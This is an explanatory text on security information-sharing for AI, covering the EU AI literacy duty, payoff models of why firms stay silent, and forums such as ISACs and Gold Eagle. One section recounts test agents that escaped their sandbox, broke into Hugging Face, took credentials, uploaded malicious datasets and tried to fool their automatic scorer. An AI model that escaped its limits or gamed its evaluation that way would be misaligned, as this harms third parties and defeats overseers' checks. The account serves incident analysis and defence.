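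Trained staff also need the authority to act on what they learn. If the insurer trains a data scientist to check the origin of letters but makes nobody responsible for refusing a bad delivery, the bad letters will still go into the model. Mink and colleagues' interviews suggest that this is common.

### The EU's AI literacy duty

The EU has tried to require some of this teaching by law. Article 4 of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 February 2025, required providers of AI systems and deployers (organisations that use the systems in their work) to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The article covered systems at every level of risk, so an insurer operating in the EU fell under it even if its claims assistant was not subject to the duties on high-risk systems described earlier.

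The AI literacy requirement in Article 4 of the EU AI Act was loose. Companies had to consider their staff's knowledge and the setting in which they used the system, but the article set no syllabus, number of hours or examination. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Poisoning and prompt injection fit under "risks", but a company could offer a course on bias and data protection without mentioning either. Under the European Commission's guidance, staff did not need a certificate. The Act's list of maximum fines does not mention Article 4, so penalties are left to the member states.

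In November 2025 the Commission proposed to remove the duty from companies. The Commission and the member states would instead encourage companies to train their staff. The proposal formed part of the 2026 amending law that also postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Guides from 2025 describe the original duty, so a company should check the amended text of Article 4 before relying on them.

An annual course of the kind that made no detectable difference in San Diego would easily have met even the original wording. A regulator checking whether staff could deal with an attack would learn more by asking the insurer which people are allowed to switch off the assistant and when they last practised doing it.

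## Security forums and the sharing of attack information

The insurer's staff can practise withdrawing a model, but they will prepare better if other companies tell them what has gone wrong. Companies, governments and researchers exchange such information in security forums. Economists can explain fairly well why sharing should help and why companies still hold back. There is less evidence on how well forums work in practice, and very little on forums that deal with AI.

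### How one warning protects many companies

Suppose 100 companies run the same compressed copy of an open-weight model that contains a planted backdoor. Each company sees only the answers its own copy gives. If each has an independent 2% chance of noticing something wrong in a given month, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If that company shares the file's hash, the other 99 can search their records and withdraw the model the same day.

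The 87% figure depends on the companies searching for backdoors in different ways. If they all used the same scanner, they would all miss the same backdoor.

Sharing also helps when no single company has enough evidence. In the earlier example of the dishonest repair company, the insurer's assistant left signs of inflated costs out of its summaries. Suppose the company's bills are 10% too high on average, while honest bills vary by about 30% around the expected cost. The insurer has only 12 claims involving the company, and the average of 12 honest bills could easily be 9% off by chance, so the excess is weak evidence. If ten insurers pooled 120 such claims, the chance error would be only about 3%, and the 10% excess would stand out. They could then tell the model's developer.

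### Why companies stay silent

A company that warns others about an attack takes on extra work and risk. Staff have to write the warning and lawyers have to check it. Customers may find out about the attack, and a regulator may start asking questions. Suppose firms A and B each gain 5 from the other's warning and lose 2 by giving their own. The table shows what each would get, with firm A's result first.

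| | Firm B shares | Firm B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A shares | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| Firm A stays silent | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A and B each choose whether to share attack information. If B shares, A gets 5 by staying silent and 3 by sharing. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and −2 by sharing. Silence is better for A by 2 in both cases, and B is in the same position. So both stay silent and get 0, although each would get 3 if both shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

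Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn reached a similar conclusion in 2003 with a model in which firms also decide how much to spend on security. Sharing lets each firm reach a given level of protection for less money. But without some added incentive, each firm tries to free-ride on the others' spending and breaks the sharing agreement, and the firms together spend too little.

In Gal-Or and Ghose's 2005 model, sharing is worth more to larger firms and to close competitors, whose customers can easily switch between their products. Sharing and security spending reinforce each other in this model, whereas in the 2003 model firms that share spend less. Both papers are theoretical, and the difference comes from their assumptions about competition.

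### What changes the payoffs

A forum's staff can make warnings anonymous by removing the sender's name. This may reduce a firm's loss from sharing from 2 to 1, but a firm that stays silent avoids even that loss, so in a single exchange the firms would still not share. Anonymity also works badly in a small industry, where members can often guess who had the problem. Protection from lawsuits reduces the loss from sharing too, but firms would still stay silent in a single exchange.

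A membership rule changes more. If only firms that give warnings receive them, a silent firm gets 0 whatever the other does. A sharing firm gets 3 if the other shares and −2 if it doesn't. With p for the chance that the other firm shares,

value of sharing = 5p − 2

which is positive when p is above 40%. The rule makes sharing possible but does not guarantee it, because two firms that expect silence from each other will both stay silent. Lower costs matter at this point. If legal protection cuts the cost of a warning from 2 to 0.5, a firm needs only a 10% chance that the other will share.

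Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can keep sharing information without a formal rule. If each permanently stops sharing with a partner that stays silent, a firm that keeps sharing gets 3 in every round, while one that stays silent gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is then at least as good as staying silent if the chance of another round is 40% or more.

A forum has trouble enforcing a rule that members must report attacks, since a firm that hides an attack looks the same as a firm that hasn't had one. A strict rule would also shut out small companies that have nothing to report, and they may need the warnings most.

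Governments can require reports and fine firms that conceal attacks. If the regulator discovers half of the concealed attacks, the fine must be worth more than 4 to outweigh the cost of 2. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy and banking, requires an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72. But a firm that is forced to report may write as little as the law allows, and other firms benefit only if the authority shares some of the information.

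The US government is still considering how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. A federal task force discussed this at a meeting on 12 November, according to a Reuters account relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

### The record of the older forums

In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that a student had released as an experiment, disabled a large part of the early internet. Response teams had no agreed way to coordinate, and in 1990 several of them founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). It now has hundreds of member teams around the world. Existing members must sponsor each new team, so a team that misuses a warning embarrasses its sponsors.

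FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass on a warning. Recipients may not share a red warning with anyone else. They may share an amber one within their organisation and with its clients, a green one with the wider community, and a clear one with anybody. The labels are not legally binding.

The United States has information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which a presidential directive called for in 1998. Each serves one sector, such as finance or electricity. Members submit reports, and the centre's staff analyse them and send out warnings that don't name the sender.

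The clearest evaluations are of Automated Indicator Sharing, a government service that distributes technical signs of attack, such as the addresses of hostile servers, to any organisation that signs up. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that most participants received these signs without contributing any, and that many signs came with too little context to be useful. In 2024 the inspector general reported that participation had fallen from 304 organisations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the volume of shared signs had fallen by 93%, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

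This is close to what the payoff table predicts, since a silent participant received as much as an active one. It doesn't show that closed groups such as the ISACs do equally badly. Those groups are harder to judge because their exchanges are private, and counting messages would not show how many attacks they had prevented.

A forum can depend heavily on its funder. MS-ISAC, the centre for US state and local governments, began charging members after its federal funding ended in September 2025. Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). In the pilot, MS-ISAC members will use OpenAI's technology to look for weaknesses and decide which to fix first.

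### The US law of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main legal protection for sharing attack information in the United States. It shields companies from lawsuits over warnings they share under its rules, protects those warnings from public-records requests, and exempts the exchange from competition law. Before sharing a warning, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

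Congress set the law to expire after ten years. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035. The Senate has not begun to debate the bill, and a vote to do so failed by 50 to 46 in July.

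Another obstacle is that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the cyber information-sharing law, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the longer extension.

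Each time the law lapses, companies again face all the drawbacks of giving a warning. Even while the law is in force, a company's lawyers may hesitate if it could expire within weeks.

The law also fits some attacks on AI poorly. Its definition of a threat excludes actions that the Constitution protects as speech. Stealing a model developer's account on a hub is clearly not protected speech, but publishing misleading text on one's own website may be, even if the author means it to poison a training corpus. A company that warned others about the site might therefore not have the law's protection. The House bill would add a definition of AI, but that might not settle the question.

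### Forums for AI

| Body | Who takes part | What they exchange | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Large developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models | Public technical reports. The warnings stay private |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Dozens of technology companies | Methods of defence | Guides, including those on signing models and responding to incidents |
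| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Companies that work with MITRE, and anyone who submits a report | Incident reports without names | A reporting channel alongside the public ATLAS catalogue |
| Gold Eagle | Three US government departments, AI developers and operators of essential services | Software flaws that AI systems find | A clearinghouse, launched in July 2026 |
| SAFE | More than 120 organisations | Reports of AI incidents and near misses, if it goes ahead | A draft proposal |

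Four developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information. The group is small and its members meet repeatedly, so by the reasoning above, sharing should be easier for them than for users of an open service. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know how many warnings members have exchanged.

MITRE's scheme, launched in October 2024, comes closest to the membership rule. Organisations that submit incidents are considered for access to the pooled reports. The Coalition for Secure AI, founded the same year, avoids the dilemma by exchanging advice instead of news of attacks. A company loses little by helping to write a guide to signing models, but the insurer can't use that guide to find out which model to withdraw this week.

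In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. More than a year later, no centre of that name seems to have opened. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, still argued for a centre to bring together information on AI threats, and described low trust between the government and AI companies as one obstacle.

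The government has instead launched Gold Eagle, which follows from an executive order of June 2026. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the program aims to stop companies from duplicating work on the same flaws, and to have government and industry engineers confirm, rank and fix them. The White House would not name the companies involved, but Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that they include developers of open-source AI models.

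Companies take part voluntarily. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises interested companies to consider how the scheme will handle liability and confidentiality. Industry associations told Congress that Gold Eagle depends on the protections in the 2015 law, so the December deadline affects it too.

Gold Eagle deals with software flaws that can be patched. It would help with a flaw in a program that loads models, but not with a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model, which have no patch.

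Members of an alliance led by NVIDIA proposed SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, on 4 August 2026 to cover more of these cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the draft provides for confidential reports, prompt notice to affected organisations, and reviews that look for lessons instead of blame. The exchange would also publish reusable tests and detection rules. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable reports because companies never publish them. Companies probably also have the least reason to share these reports, since nobody outside would otherwise find out.

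Some broader forums discuss AI security without exchanging warnings about particular attacks. France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in 2018, and more than a thousand governments, companies and other organisations have endorsed its nine principles. The Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting open to anyone, makes no binding decisions. UN member states have also discussed computer security in a series of working groups, and since 2024 they have had a directory of national officials to contact during an incident. The directory is the most directly useful of these, because a government that traces an attack to servers abroad can use it to find the right official to contact.

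### Who knew what about the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the hub where the insurer had downloaded its model. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August let readers compare what each company knew at the time.

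| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal software store. They let the test continue | Not involved |
| 5–6 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the store. They shut it down and tell its maker, JFrog, about a flaw | Not involved |
| 11–13 July | Does not know that its agents are inside Hugging Face | Detects the intrusion and begins to contain it |
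| 16 July | Learns of the intrusion from the public disclosure | Announces an attack by an AI agent system, but doesn't know whose |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack has affected its data | Continues its investigation |
| 19 July | Another alert shows unusual activity, with no known link to Hugging Face | Continues its investigation |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | Confirms that it had already replaced two of the same credentials |
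| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | Works with OpenAI on the investigation |

Neither company could have explained the attack alone, because Hugging Face did not know who the intruder was and OpenAI did not know that the agents it had seen misbehaving had reached another company. The companies found the connection on the day they compared credentials. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that the network name of OpenAI's software store had appeared in its investigation. If Hugging Face had noticed the name by 17 July, when OpenAI called as a customer, asking about it then might have saved three days.

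The companies did this by talking directly, which was easy because they already knew each other. A forum might have helped if they had not. But most of the delay was inside OpenAI. Its staff had seen signs of trouble on 27 June and 5 July, and OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its incident leaders did not yet understand that the agents were exchanging messages, and no outside body could have passed on a warning that OpenAI's own staff had not recognised.

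The agents escaped on 8 July through a different flaw in the same software store. OpenAI's 6 July warning about the first flaw could help JFrog's other customers, but it did not protect them from the second, which nobody had found yet.

Nobody found that the agents had altered a model or dataset hosted on Hugging Face. On 16 July the company reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and said it had checked its own published software. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, more detailed account in which the company found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with OpenAI's test, and that the attack had affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

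But the agents did add material, since they got in by uploading malicious datasets. They had also found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the site. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of a tampered software package does not show that the agents lacked the access to make one. Intruders with similar access and a different goal might have replaced a popular model.

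OpenAI's (2026) early explanation of the attack, published on 21 July, was incomplete. It described agents looking for the answers to their test. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published a 91-page analysis. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, they found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used an improvised message board joined the attack.

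Companies should probably share technical indicators, such as stolen credentials, immediately and explanations later. On 20 July the credentials were enough to identify the source, while an independent account of the agents' motives took another five weeks.

OpenAI chose the investigators and asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their report does not independently cover the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first to establish basic facts.

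The case also shows what a company might fear from disclosure. Schneier asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the US law against computer hacking, and compared the attack to the Morris worm. OpenAI came forward a day after finding the connection, but Hugging Face was already investigating and had reported the attack to law enforcement. A company's incentives to disclose are different when the other side may soon find out anyway.

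When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead, and advises other defenders to have one ready. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) came from a community of corporate security chiefs on 27 July, 11 days after the first disclosure. That is reasonably quick for a forum, but much too slow to help anyone during an attack that lasted a few days.

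### Objections and replies

A warning shared in a forum can leak to the attacker, and the risk grows with the number of members. Forums can limit the damage by labelling warnings to show who may see them, and by sharing the signs of an attack without the method. For example, an insurer can use the hash of a backdoored file to find its own copy, and the hash does not reveal how to make such a file.

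Companies usually report a software flaw to its maker before disclosing it publicly. OpenAI's statement of 21 July did not name the software store its agents had exploited, and the company named the product a week later, after reporting the flaw to the maker. Poisoned web pages are harder to handle, because a description that lets developers search for the text also tells the attacker which pages to rewrite.

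Competition law is a weaker objection to sharing attack information than it may seem. The US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of security information was unlikely to cause problems, and the 2015 law provides an exemption while it remains in force. The risk depends on what companies exchange. If ten insurers pooled their repair bills to detect a poisoned model, they would be sharing prices, which concerns competition authorities. They could instead give the bills to an independent analyst who reports only whether one company's costs stand out. AI developers would also need legal advice before using a forum to agree that none of them will release a certain kind of model.

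Large firms may dominate these forums. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum are among the largest AI developers, and Gal-Or and Ghose's model implies that large firms gain most from sharing. Members could also favour defences that only they can afford, or describe smaller rivals' products as the main danger. SAFE's draft would prevent any single vendor from controlling its findings, though the alliance that proposed it has NVIDIA in its name. Publishing warnings once members have had time to act would do more for a company like the insurer, which is unlikely to get a seat on a forum.

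There may be too many forums. An incident like the one at Hugging Face could be reported to most of the bodies in the table, and a team responding to an attack will not fill in a separate form for each. Some overlap is harmless if the bodies accept the same report and pass it on to each other. Gold Eagle is responsible for removing duplicates, but only for software flaws.

Critics can also say that forums mostly talk. That is fair for the Paris Call and the Internet Governance Forum if they are judged by attacks prevented, although governments have to agree on what they expect of each other before they can complain about a violation. A forum for exchanging warnings could answer the criticism by publishing figures that reveal nothing confidential, such as how many members contributed a warning in the past year and the typical number of days between detection and warning. None of the AI forums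 described here appears to publish either figure.
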